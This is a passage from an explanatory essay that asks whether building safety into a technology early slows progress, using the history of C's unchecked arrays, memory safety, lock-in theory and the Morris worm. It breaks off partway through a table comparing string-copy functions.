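# Does building safety in early slow technical progress? Evidence from programming language history

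## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A programming language is a notation for giving instructions to a computer. Its designers decide which mistakes the language rules out and which the programmer must avoid, usually before anyone has written much in it. In the early 1960s Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, designed a version of the language ALGOL 60 for the machines of Elliott Brothers, a London manufacturer. Every program written in it tested each access to a list of values before making it. The designers of C, which dates from the early 1970s and still underlies most operating systems, left that test to the programmer. Software companies and governments have spent decades dealing with the errors that occur when the test is missing.

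Early safety means building a safety property into a language or interface before much depends on it, as Hoare did with his compiler. A retrofit adds such a property to a language, interface or body of code already in wide use. The main obstacle to a retrofit is the installed base, which is all the code, tools and habits that depend on a design and must change with it.

"Does early safety slow technical progress?" is too vague to test. Nearly every check takes some time or effort, so the answer would nearly always be a trivial yes. A testable question is whether building in a safety property early delays useful results compared with adding the same property later, and for whom. The answer may differ for the programmer who struggles with a strict language, the company that sells the product and the hospital that loses its files to an attack.

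### Memory, pointers and a write past the end

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, and the number of a cell is its address. A variable is a named place in that row. An array is a run of neighbouring places that hold values of the same kind, and a program picks out one of them by its index, which in C counts from zero. A pointer is a value that holds an address, so that the program can follow it to whatever sits there. (A reference does the same job, usually with tighter limits on what the program may do with it.)

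To find an element, the machine multiplies the index by the size of one element and adds the result to the address where the array starts. Nothing in that arithmetic marks where the array ends. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, illustrate the consequence with a few lines of C, shortened here to an array of three elements:

```c
int array[3] = {0};   // elements 0, 1 and 2
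int target = 5;       // an unrelated variable
array[2] = 6;         // the last element: fine
array[3] = 7;         // there is no element 3
```

Suppose each whole number takes four cells, the array starts at address 1000, and the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions) puts `target` directly after the array. The last line then writes to 1000 + 3 × 4 = 1012.

| Address | What lives there | Before the last line | After it |
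|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | `array[0]` | 0 | 0 |
| 1004 | `array[1]` | 0 | 0 |
| 1008 | `array[2]` | 6 | 6 |
| 1012 | `target` | 5 | 7 |

The program has changed a variable that the line never mentions, and it keeps running as normal. With another compiler, something else might be stored in that memory. The C standard calls this undefined behaviour and "imposes no requirements" on what follows. In an example from an O'Reilly textbook, a small program that writes past the end of a one-element array prints an error message about the permissions on a password file, then crashes. An outsider who can influence the index or the value can exploit the error. One such error in a system of millions of lines can be enough for an attacker to take complete control, according to Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*.

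A bounds check tests whether an index lies inside an array before the program uses the element at that index. For the last line above, it would test whether 3 is at least 0 and less than 3, and because 3 fails that test, it would stop the program before the write, leaving `target` at 5. The Rust Book's *Unrecoverable Errors with panic!*, part of the manual for the newer language Rust, demonstrates this with a request for index 99 in a list of three. The program halts, reports the line where the error occurred and prints "index out of bounds: the len is 3 but the index is 99". The check doesn't correct the programmer's mistake, and halting is itself harmful in software that must never stop, but the program fails at the mistake, before it can overwrite neighbouring data.

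### Memory safety, stale pointers and null

Bounds checks are one ingredient of memory safety, the guarantee that a program reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use at that moment. *The Meaning of Memory Safety* (Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce, 2017) defines this property by what a programmer can rely on rather than by a list of forbidden errors, partly because programmers disagree about what belongs on such a list. Many working C programs, for example, deliberately use pointer arithmetic that the standard leaves undefined. Under the paper's definition, if a piece of code in a memory-safe language runs twice, with changes only to the parts of memory it cannot reach, then both runs go on forever, both stop with an error, or both finish with equivalent results and leave the unreachable parts unchanged. For example, a routine that unpacks image files, however badly written, cannot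 alter an unrelated window on the screen.

The words "at that moment" in the definition cover a separate danger. Programs request blocks of memory as they need them and release them afterwards for reuse. If a program follows a pointer to a block it has already released, it may read or overwrite data stored there since. Programmers call this use after free. The index can still be in range, so a bounds check alone does not prevent this error.

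Azevedo de Amorim and his co-authors build a model language that prevents invalid memory accesses. A pointer in this language is a pair (*i*, *n*), where *i* identifies a block of memory and *n* is a position within it. Each new block gets an identifier that appears nowhere else in the program's memory. Adding 1 to a pointer gives (*i*, *n* + 1), and no arithmetic can change *i*. An access succeeds only if block *i* still exists and contains position *n*, so releasing a block immediately disables every remaining pointer to it. Storing and comparing these identifiers on a real machine takes space and time. Many languages instead use garbage collection, in which the system reclaims a block automatically, and only when the program can no longer reach it. That can also slow a program. Rust avoids most of the run-time work through rules about which part of a program owns each block.

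A null reference points to no object, and using it as if it did is an error. For example, a program might look up a customer, get null because there is no match, and then try to read a postal address from it. Hoare introduced null references in 1965, and he writes in the abstract for his QCon London talk *Null References* that he could not resist adding them because they were so easy to implement. Only some null errors violate memory safety. In Java, which is memory-safe, using null as an object produces a well-defined error, while in C it is undefined behaviour, like other memory errors.

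All of these remain problems. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes a list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. In the 2025 list, writes outside the bounds of a block ranked fifth (SecurityWeek, 2025), use after free seventh, out-of-bounds reads eighth and null errors thirteenth (MITRE, 2025).

### Checking before the program runs, or while it runs

A run-time check happens every time the running program reaches it. A compile-time check happens once, when the compiler reads the program, and the compiler refuses to translate a program that fails. In *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, his Turing Award lecture, Hoare (1980) recalled how colleagues on the ALGOL committee persuaded him that a notation should make as many errors as possible either impossible to write or detectable by the compiler. He accepted that this would make programs longer, and suggested that a programmer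 would gladly type everything out three times if a fairy godmother then removed all the errors.

A run-time check uses machine time, while a compile-time check uses the programmer's time. The programmer has to put enough information in the program for the compiler to check it, and the compiler still rejects some safe programs that it can't verify. *Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) describes Rust as making this trade-off. Most languages need both kinds of check, since a compiler can't determine in advance which index a user will type.

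Neither kind makes a guarantee absolute. Rust lets programmers mark sections as `unsafe`, where the compiler permits operations that it cannot verify, and much of Rust's standard library depends on such sections. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports that a Microsoft team using an AI-powered scanner found several flaws in the library, some of which ordinary safe code could trigger. When languages are compared, "safe" therefore means that the unverified part is small and marked, not that there is none.

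### What "slow" can mean, and what waiting costs

Three different costs hide in the word "slow".

- Run-time cost means slower programs: a sorting routine that tests every index does more work than one that does not.
- Development cost means slower programmers: an engineer spends an afternoon rearranging correct code until the compiler accepts it.
- Adoption cost means fewer users and late tools: a company stays with C because the library it needs does not yet exist in the safer language.

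A design can add little overhead of one kind and a lot of another. Run-time overhead is the easiest to measure, and it depends heavily on the machine. On the Elliott computers it included space, because a program even one word too large for main storage could not run at all. Yet when Hoare's team later offered customers an option to switch the checks off for speed, the customers unanimously declined, having seen how often index errors turned up in real use. This account comes from the designer and covers only people who had already bought the product, so it is weak evidence about buyers whom the checks may have put off. It does show that some users of very slow machines thought the checks worth the overhead. On modern hardware the overhead can be tiny. Watson and colleagues cite Google's experience of switching on bounds checks in the C++ standard library, which added less than 1% to run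 time.

Development cost has usually meant the time of human programmers, but that definition fits less well as AI agents write more of the code. Matsakis (2026), in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, argues that Rust suits such agents well. He is one of Rust's designers and says he "happens" to think so. Without measurements, the claim is best treated as his opinion.

Adoption cost partly follows from the other two. The AI researcher Jan Leike makes this point about AI alignment in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He separates the performance lost by making an AI system behave as intended, the effort this takes, and the delay before release. He argues that all three discourage adoption because companies in a competitive market cannot accept much of any of them.

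Those who delay safety, however, must retrofit it later and bear the harm done in the meantime. Watson and colleagues repeat an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost about $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line, and put the existing stock of C and C++ at several billion lines. The cost estimate comes from a presentation slide and is reliable to an order of magnitude at best. Rewriting is also the most expensive form of retrofit. Google added its bounds checks to existing code, and the result supports both building safety in early and adding it later, since including the checks from the start would be a small burden today and this particular retrofit was not ruinous.

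Watson and colleagues report that memory-safety flaws have made up around two thirds of critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and similar base software for over two decades. They trace the harm from the Morris worm of 1988, an early program that spread itself across the internet, to recent ransomware. The companies that chose the unsafe tools keep the savings from skipping the checks, while most of the losses fall later on customers and the public. A manufacturer can therefore be right that early safety would have delayed its product, even when it would have saved society time and money.

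The conflict is also narrower than arguments about programming languages tend to suggest. Memory-safe languages with garbage collection, such as Java, have been used for decades in software that can tolerate their overhead. Gaynor, in *Defining the memory safe problem*, places the difficulty in systems software that, for performance reasons, needs direct control over memory and can't use a garbage collector, such as operating systems and parts of web browsers.

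### Language models in brief

Developers of AI systems now face a similar choice about when to build safety in. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it produces answers by predicting repeatedly. The text it receives is the prompt. Developers commonly join their own instructions and the user's input into a single string, which allows prompt injection, in which input meant as data acts as an instruction. Pretraining is the first, large training stage, in which the model learns to predict text in general. Post-training covers the later stages that shape its behaviour, for example by training it on sample requests paired with acceptable replies. Williams-King and colleagues note that most safety training comes after pretraining and therefore class it as a retrofit.

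### What would count as evidence

If early safety slows progress, we should see at least one of three effects. Teams of similar skill might take longer to deliver the same function in a checked language, even after they have learned it. Checked programs might run too slowly for the work people need them to do. Or checked languages might lose users to less strict ones because of the checks, not because they lack libraries or marketing. If early safety does not slow progress, delivery in a checked language should take no longer once debugging and repair are included, and adding checks later, plus the damage done before then, should cost more than including them from the start. Mixed results are quite possible, since a check might delay a program's first release but speed up later ones.

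*New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive remedy for such vulnerabilities. This judgement is about security and is not based on any measurement of speed, so it does not settle whether building safety in early slows technical progress.

Raw counts of reported flaws also mislead, because equal counts for Rust and C would not mean equal danger. Kobzol (2026) warns in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that the two communities treat potential vulnerabilities differently. As without.boats explains in *What constitutes a vulnerability?*, Rust developers file a report when a library merely makes it possible for someone's safe code to cause a memory error. In C, a library that callers can misuse in the same way is considered normal.

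The deeper difficulty is that nobody can return to the 1970s, add bounds checks to C, and see whether the language still spreads. C's success coincided with the success of the Unix operating system and the hardware limits of the day, and comparing the popularity of languages cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the missing checks.

Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. One method is to review old bugs and ask which ones a safer language would have prevented. In *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security*, Gaynor cites an estimate that writing Firefox's page-styling component in Rust from the start would have avoided 51 bugs, or 73.9% of those examined. The estimate doesn't address whether using Rust would have delayed the component's release.

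Fil-C, a recent compiler that Sarnacki discusses, comes closer to an actual safe C. It makes existing C programs stop on an invalid memory access by combining garbage collection with a record of which memory each pointer may access. But it appeared some fifty years after C, runs on vastly faster machines, and works on code written without such checks in mind. Tests of Fil-C can measure the overhead of safety in C programs now, but not the burden it would have placed on programmers in 1975 or how many of them would have chosen another language.

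## Theory: why waiting could cost more, and why it could cost less

Nobody can test how computing would have developed if C had been safer in the 1970s, so arguments about timing rely on general theories of how technologies spread and age. Most of these theories come from outside computing, and some support both sides.

### Early ignorance and late rigidity

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify the change. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

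His example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but they could not foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time those harms were obvious, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that change is also harder by then because groups with an interest in keeping the technology as it is have formed around it.

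The dilemma supports acting early only if designers can tell what to act on. Collingridge doubted that they could and recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. A language designer might follow this advice by hiding how arrays are stored, so that a later compiler could attach a length to each one without breaking old programs. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much flexibility to pay for requires the foresight that Collingridge thought impossible. He adds that foresight comes in degrees, since people could predict the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a petrol car in 1908.

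Array errors look more like the electric car. Hoare's customers in the 1960s already knew how often bad indexes occurred, but they could hardly have known how much damage strangers would do with them once computers were networked. Early designers' ignorance is therefore a better excuse for underestimating the harm than for overlooking the fault.

### How a design gets locked in

Economists explain more precisely why change becomes hard. Their account starts from increasing returns, where a technology becomes more useful to each adopter as more people adopt it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two new technologies, A and B, that compete for adopters who arrive in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

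Suppose people choose between two technologies, A and B. Each person gets 10 extra units of value from their favourite, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. While A and B have similar numbers of users, everyone chooses their favourite. But if chance puts B 11 users ahead, even people who prefer A do better with B, so everyone chooses B from then on and its lead keeps growing. If each adopter instead made a technology less valuable, a large lead would shrink as people chose the other one.

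The winner need not be the better technology. In a later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge the winner, and that expectations about which technology will win can make lock-in worse.

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, estimated that the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, when rival layouts were still appearing. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even though newer mechanisms no longer needed it. David named three conditions for this kind of lock-in:

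- Technical interrelatedness: a keyboard is worth little without typists who know its layout.
- Economies of scale: the whole system becomes cheaper to use as more people join it.
- Quasi-irreversible investment: typists cannot easily exchange one trained habit for another.

A programming language seems to meet all three, with compilers and libraries in place of keyboards and programmers in place of typists.

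Researchers disagree about whether QWERTY was a mistake. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis's *The Fable of the Keys* reviewed typing experiments and the history of competing keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Galbraith and Kay's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) defends the original design on mechanical grounds. Early typewriters jammed when neighbouring typebars, the metal strips that carry the letters, rose in quick succession. In the text of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, QWERTY puts consecutive letters on neighbouring typebars 146 times, compared with 2,358 times for the Dvorak layout. This is good evidence that QWERTY suited the machine of 1873, but a layout can stay in use after the reason for it has gone.

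Laboratory tests have not settled how common bad lock-in is. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) cites an experiment by Hossain and Morgan in which people chose between competing platforms. In sixty runs they never got stuck on the inferior one, even when it had a head start. Heggedal and Helland (2012) reproduced this result, but it disappeared when they raised some of the payoffs that players receive when they fail to coordinate, even though the superior platform remained just as superior. Avoiding bad lock-in therefore seems to depend on details that will not reliably be present in real markets.

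The dispute about QWERTY's quality matters less to the question of early safety than how hard it is to switch. C may have been an excellent choice for its first machines and still be hard to leave. Lock-in also hinders some repairs much more than others. Replacing a language requires people to abandon code and habits, whereas Google's bounds checks in the C++ standard library let programmers keep using the language they already knew.

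### Do faults get more expensive with age?

Software engineers also argue for acting early, because a fault costs far more to fix the later they find it. Barry Boehm, an American specialist in software costs, reported this in 1976, and his book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) made the claim famous. The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier mistakes, so correcting one sentence in a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, along with tests and manuals. In Boehm's figures, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold on large projects before the software reached customers, and less on small ones.

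In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the evidence behind this rule and found that most citations led back to Boehm's book. In one widely used table of nine supposed studies, only the entry from that book used real project data. The others included invented examples and a pen-and-paper exercise.

They then tested the rule on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a management method from the institute that employed two of the paper's four authors. Developers timed their work and recorded the phases in which they introduced and removed each defect. The researchers estimated how long each fix took by dividing the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed.

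The researchers did not find the large increases. A coding mistake took a median of 10 minutes to resolve in code review, 13 in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing with users. Requirements mistakes took 13 minutes at the first review, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing, but fix times varied so much that these differences were not statistically significant. The only statistically significant increase was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes in an early review and 24 in unit testing. Even among the slowest tenth of fixes, times grew no more than about threefold.

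This is strong evidence against a universal law, but it has little bearing on repairing a programming language. The median project lasted 61 days, and the data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues also accept that late changes to a system's basic architecture, such as the overall design of an aircraft carrier, may still be ruinous. The way a language handles arrays is architecture in this sense, because every program relies on it. Boehm's curve also describes single projects, so it is no better a guide, and we can't assume its hundredfold multiplier holds for languages.

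Another difference is that the rule concerns one fault within a project becoming harder to fix, whereas in a language each fix could stay as easy as ever while the number of places that need it keeps growing.

### Why a designer might wait

Collingridge's point about ignorance is one reason to wait, because a check against the wrong danger is wasted and may itself become hard to remove. Another reason is that most designs are abandoned before anyone needs to repair them. David describes Christopher Sholes, whose machine introduced QWERTY, as the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. Perfecting the other fifty-one machines would have done little for later typists. The example shows how waiting can avoid wasted work, but the argument depends on what share of designs survive, and calculating that share for programming languages would require counting even the ones everyone has forgotten.

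Richard Gabriel made a more ambitious argument in *The Rise of Worse is Better*. He ran a company that sold tools for Lisp, a language then popular in AI research, and by 1989 it was struggling while C and the Unix operating system flourished. The essay contrasts two styles of design. Followers of "the right thing" insist on correctness and a simple interface, even if the implementation becomes complicated. Those who follow "worse is better" put a simple implementation first and will give up some correctness, consistency and completeness to keep it simple.

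He illustrated the contrast with a program whose long request to the operating system is interrupted. A "right thing" system undoes the partial work and restarts the request, so the programmer never notices. Unix could return an error code and leave the program to check for it and try again. That made Unix easier to write, but every programmer had to remember to include the check. C's designers made the same trade when they left bounds checks to the programmer.

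Gabriel argued that systems built in the second style spread early. A simple system will run on the half of computers that are slower or smaller than the median, and if it provides even half of what people want, it spreads before the better design is finished. Its users then have a reason to improve it. Gabriel thought that the Lisp compilers of 1987 were about as good as the C compilers, but far more experts wanted to improve C. On this view, the choice is between a safe design that few people use and a flawed one that thousands of people are improving. In *Is Worse Really Better?* (1992), he described this as an evolutionary argument, in which a system that spreads widely before its rivals arrive can shape the environment in which they must compete.

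This argument relies on Arthur's mechanism but leads to the opposite advice. If early leads become permanent, a designer risks either spreading a fault that nobody can remove or releasing a safe design too late for anyone to adopt it. Which risk matters more depends on how much the safety property delays or complicates the design. Gabriel wrote about simplicity in general, and safety isn't always the complicated option. Hoare's index checks, for example, ran on a very small machine. His null references fit Gabriel's theory better because they were unsafe and easy to implement.

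Gabriel soon criticized his own essay in *Worse is Better is Worse*, written under the pseudonym "Nickieben Bourbaki". He argued that the two styles had never competed directly. Unix spread on the PDP-11, a cheap and popular minicomputer whose main alternative operating system was far worse, while the better systems that Gabriel admired ran on a much more expensive machine. On this account, Unix succeeded largely because of the hardware, and was "the right thing" for the computers its users could afford. He also called the advice to aim for half of the right thing "corrosive".

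In the original essay, Gabriel expected early users to become accustomed to accepting less, which weakens the promise of later improvement. In a 2000 conference paper, *Back to the Future*, he complained that people fiercely defend inferior languages once they are popular, and told of a NASA official who refused to let successful spacecraft software receive an award unless its developers rewrote it in C. About a month later, in a second conference paper with the same title (Gabriel, 2000), he argued the reverse and praised slow growth and close attention to detail. After more than a decade, he wrote on his website, Dreamsongs, "I still can't decide."

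### A small model of the repair bill

Some of this disagreement comes down to arithmetic. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that the installed base of unsafe code grows by a fraction *g* each year, while the cost of repairing one unit of it falls by a fraction *d*. Then:

```
bill after t years = bill today × [(1 + g) × (1 − d)]^t
```

The bill grows only if (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) is greater than 1. If *g* = 50% and *d* = 20%, the product is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and after ten years the bill is 6.2 times its original size. If *d* is 40% instead, the product is 0.9, and the bill shrinks to about a third of its original size over the same period. With *g* at 50%, the bill stays constant if unit cost falls by a third each year.

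Both rates can change. If programmers write all new code in a safe language, *g* drops to zero even if nobody repairs any old code. Better translation tools raise *d*. The rate *d* can also be negative, and it can differ between parts of one system. In David's history, changing keyboards became steadily cheaper for typewriter makers while the cost of retraining typists rose, so the makers adapted their machines to the typists.

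Two more quantities can reverse the answer. The first is the chance that the design survives. A failed design needs no repair, so the expected repair cost is multiplied by this chance. The second is the harm that a surviving design does before it is repaired. Suppose that each unit of unsafe code causes yearly harm worth 1% of what it would cost to repair today. Over ten years, the growing amount of unsafe code then does harm worth 1.1 times today's repair cost. The table gives the expected cost of waiting ten years as a multiple of the cost of repairing everything now. It assumes that failed designs do little harm before they fail, and it ignores interest.

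| Chance that the design survives | Unit cost falls 20% a year | Unit cost falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.15 |

If a language has only a 10% chance of surviving, waiting to add safety is the better choice even when adding it later takes six times as much work. But if the language is certain to survive, it is better to build safety in early, even when waiting would cut the work by two thirds, because of the harm done in the meantime.

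The table leaves out the burden that a check places on programmers and machines during those ten years. It also treats a design's chance of survival as the same with or without the check, which Gabriel denied. If a check lowers a design's chance of spreading, its owner loses a matching share of the design's value. Society loses less, since a rival design may do the same job.

To choose between early safety and a retrofit in a real case, one would need these quantities from the historical record:

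- how fast the unsafe code grew, and whether the growth stopped once a safer language was available;
- what it cost to repair a unit of that code, and whether the cost rose or fell over time;
- how much harm the fault did each year before the repair;
- what the check itself cost in run time, development time and adoption;
- what share of new designs lasted long enough to need repair;
- how much the designers knew about the fault when they made their choice.

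## Case history: C's unchecked arrays and strings

### Checked languages before C

Bounds checks were in commercial use about ten years before C. Hoare's team at Elliott Brothers delivered its ALGOL 60 compiler in mid-1963, and every program it compiled checked each array index against the array's lower and upper bounds. The first of Hoare's four design principles for the compiler, which he called "security", required these checks. The second required compact programs, because extra memory was expensive and slow to arrive. To satisfy both, he started from a small subset of ALGOL 60, and the finished compiler still lacked several features of the full language. By his account, customers chose to keep the checks and remembered the system fondly for its efficiency as well as its reliability.

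An operating system is a harder test than a customer's own program, because it manages memory directly and everything else depends on its speed. The best early comparison is Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs began in the 1960s. Its developers knew that the manufacturer Burroughs had already written an operating system in ALGOL. They considered BCPL, an ancestor of C, but chose PL/I, a much larger language in which every character string has a maximum length. When a PL/I program copies a long string into a shorter one, the compiled code cuts off the excess, even when full checking of lengths is switched off.

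This seems to have worked. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, found "essentially no buffer overflows" in the published history of Multics security problems. A buffer is an array that holds incoming or outgoing data, and an overflow is a write past its end. Karger and Schell had tested Multics for the US Air Force in the 1970s and found serious flaws of other kinds. But they also credit the hardware. For example, Multics machines could block the execution of data as instructions, which defeats most overflow attacks.

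Multics was also large and late. Dennis Ritchie, who designed C, wrote in his 1993 history *The Development of the C Language* that by 1969 even the researchers at Bell Labs believed its promises would be fulfilled "only too late and too expensively". The innermost part of Multics occupied about 628K bytes in 1973, while the first version of Unix for the PDP-11 minicomputer fitted into 12K. Multics did far more, so string lengths can explain very little of that difference. PL/I itself was an obstacle, though, because the few people who started Unix thought that writing a compiler for any of the major languages was far beyond their resources.

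### Why C's arrays carry no length

Ken Thompson, a Bell Labs researcher, started Unix on a PDP-7 with 8K words of memory. For this machine he wrote B, a cut-down version of BCPL. B has only one kind of value, the cell, and treats memory as a row of cells. Declaring an array `V` of ten elements sets aside ten cells, plus one more, named `V`, that holds the address of the first. The expression `V[i]` adds `i` to the address in `V` and uses whatever is there, and the program keeps no record of the array's length.

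When Ritchie turned B into C between 1971 and 1973, he changed this scheme because he wanted to describe data exactly as it lay on disk. A Unix directory entry was a file number followed by a fourteen-character name, with no room between them for a cell holding an address. Ritchie stopped storing the address and had the compiler produce it whenever a program mentioned the array's name. Most existing B programs continued to work.

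The directory entry had no room for a stored length either, but the array did not need one because the compiler can read the fourteen in the declaration. C loses the length later, when a program passes the array to a function. The function receives only an address, even if the programmer declares that it takes an array. In *C's Biggest Mistake*, Walter Bright (2009), who designed the rival language D, argues that this conversion has caused more trouble than null pointers. He also blames it for C's strings, which need some other way to show where they end.

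BCPL stored the number of characters at the front of each string. B dropped the count and marked the end with a special character, and C marks it with a zero byte. Assemblers for the older PDP-6 and PDP-10 had already offered strings of this kind, as a contributor to the classiccmp mailing list (2011) points out.

Some of the reasons for these choices were real limits.

- **Speed.** B programs ran so slowly that the group ruled out rewriting Unix in B. C had to compete with assembly language, in which programmers write out machine instructions almost one by one. Ritchie even counted it against B that each use of a pointer required a small conversion of its address. A bounds check costs at least as much, so a checked C might not have persuaded its own authors to use it for Unix.
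- **Memory.** On the 16-bit PDP-11, sending a length along with an array's address would have doubled two bytes to four. The whole machine had 24K bytes. This was a real expense, but it applied to each pointer and not to each element of an array.
- **Simplicity.** Ritchie notes that arrays of flexible size in ALGOL 68 needed so much machinery that some compilers left part of it out. Pascal avoided the machinery by fixing the size of every array in advance, and programmers found this confining.

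Ritchie's two reasons for dropping the string count were closer to convenience. First, BCPL's count had only 8 or 9 bits, which limited a string to 255 or 511 characters. A two-byte count would have removed that limit and taken one more byte per string than the terminator. Second, maintaining a count seemed "less convenient". However, with a terminator, a program has to search for the end of a string to learn its length, which takes time at run time.

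Compatibility also mattered early, when the existing programs were the work of a few colleagues at one laboratory. When Ritchie gave C a separate operator for "and" in conditions, he kept an awkward rule about the order of operations so that converting B programs would be less painful. Programmers have had to add easily forgotten brackets ever since, and he later regretted the decision. Changing the existing programs would have taken little work by later standards, but it did not seem that way to the people who would have had to do it.

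Ritchie admits that checking types and the connections between parts of a program "did not seem as important then as they became later". Memory and speed explain why C did not test every access, but they explain less well why it discarded the information a later compiler would have needed to add the test.

### How `gets()` and `strcpy()` fail

C's standard library, the set of ready-made functions supplied with the language, inherited the problem. The function `gets()` reads a line of input into a buffer:

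```c
char line[512];
gets(line);
```

`gets()` receives only the address where `line` begins. It copies characters there until the input line ends, then adds a zero byte. A line of up to 511 characters fits in the 512-byte buffer. If somebody sends 600 characters, the function writes 601 bytes, and the last 89 go past the end of the buffer. The caller cannot make this call safe when a stranger controls the input, because the function has no parameter for the buffer's size and the caller sees the text only after `gets()` has stored it.

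When one function calls another, the machine stores a return address, the place in the program where it should continue afterwards. On many machines, this address sits a little past the end of the called function's local arrays, in the same region of memory. An attacker can send a line that contains machine instructions and is long enough to replace the return address with the address of those instructions. When the function finishes, the machine runs the attacker's code. On Multics, this region grew in the opposite direction, so an overflow would have hit unused space instead.

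The function `strcpy()` copies a string up to and including its terminating zero byte. It isn't given the size of the destination either, but here the program can measure the source string before copying it, because the string already exists. A programmer who first reserves enough memory for the string and its terminator can use `strcpy()` safely. One who forgets to, or who miscounts, may write past the end of the destination. For example, "Margaret" has eight letters and needs nine bytes, so copying it into an eight-byte array puts a zero in whatever comes next in memory.

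### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a self-spreading program began to break into computers on the internet, eventually reaching thousands of machines. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, worked from reconstructions of its code and traced one of the ways it got in to `gets()` in `fingerd`, a small service that answered requests for information about a computer's users. `fingerd` read each request into a 512-byte buffer, as in the example above, and on many systems it ran with full administrative rights, according to UC Davis' *Vulnerability Description*.

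The worm also spread by exploiting a debugging option in the mail program `sendmail`, which accepted commands in place of a recipient's address, and by guessing passwords, comparing likely words with a publicly readable file of encrypted ones. Bounds checks would have closed only the `fingerd` route, so the total damage is a poor measure of the harm done by C's unchecked arrays. The worm matters to this history because it publicly demonstrated that a missing bounds check could give a stranger control of a machine.

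Contemporaries differed on how surprising that was. Spafford writes that experienced C programmers knew about the flaw in such functions and went on using them. Yet the internet engineer Paul Vixie, in a message quoted in Appcanary's *A tale of two worms, three vulnerabilities, and one National Security Agency*, called the `fingerd` bug "a big surprise" and the method "One Very Neat Trick". The two accounts are compatible because programmers knew that an overlong line could corrupt a program, but far fewer had considered that an attacker could control the corruption.

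Repairing the affected code was easy, but changing the language took much longer. Within about five weeks, the Berkeley group that maintained this version of Unix had searched its network services for `gets()`, found it in only two, and published a corrected `fingerd`. Spafford warned that the forthcoming American standard for C was about to make such functions official. The standards committee finished its work at the end of 1989 and included `gets()`. Ritchie explains that the committee's job was to write down the C that people already used. The 2011 revision of the standard, C11, removed `gets()` 23 years after the worm.

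### Arrays that know their size

Some programmers asked for a more fundamental fix before the first C standard was complete. In a 1988 discussion in TUHS's *Conformant Arrays in C*, one participant pointed out that Pascal's international standard already let a function accept arrays of varying size. Another objected that passing size information with an array's address was "incompatible with current treatment of arrays".

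Safety was not what they were after. The complaint sent to the committee was that C made it harder than Fortran to write libraries for linear algebra. To find row *i*, column *j* of a table, a program calculates

```
address = start + (i × number of columns + j) × size of one element
```

so a function that receives only the start of the table can't find anything in it.

In September 1990, Ritchie proposed a solution for the same numerical programmers. A new kind of pointer would carry both the array's address and its bounds, and existing valid programs would remain valid. He wanted the bounds for locating elements and working out sizes. He did not ask for a test of each index, although a compiler could have used the bounds for that. In a forum post, *Dennis Ritchie's proposal for slices in C*, Backus (2024) treats the proposal as proof that C's creator had recognized the language's biggest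 mistake in 1990, which credits Ritchie with a motive he did not express.

The committee did not adopt the idea. Its 1999 revision, C99, allowed arrays whose size the program sets at run time, but only as local variables, a limit that Animats' *Arrays for C* criticizes. Bright objects that C99 still kept an array's address and length separate. In 2009 he proposed the notation `char a[..]` for a parameter that holds both, with a bounds check on each access. He accepted that this would not help existing code.

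*SoftBound* (Nagarakatte, Zhao and colleagues, 2009) calls adding checks to that code without changing it "extremely challenging". It gives three causes: unrestricted pointer arithmetic, the confusion of pointers with arrays, and programmers' ability to see and rely on how data is laid out in memory. Ritchie needed that visible layout for his sixteen-byte directory entries on disk. By 2009, the decision that met this need was an obstacle to making C safe.

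### `strlcpy()`: a small repair that took decades

A more modest approach leaves arrays alone and supplies better copying functions. In 1996 the developers of OpenBSD, a version of Unix that emphasizes security, searched their system for overflows. They found many calls to `strcpy()` without a length check and widespread misuse of `strncpy()`, an older function that takes a limit (Miller and de Raadt 1999, *strlcpy and strlcat*). Their replacement, `strlcpy()`, takes the full size of the destination and always ends the string properly. The table shows what each function does when it copies "Margaret" into an eight-byte array.

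| Function | Contents of the array | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `strcpy()` | `Margaret` | Writes the zero byte past the end |
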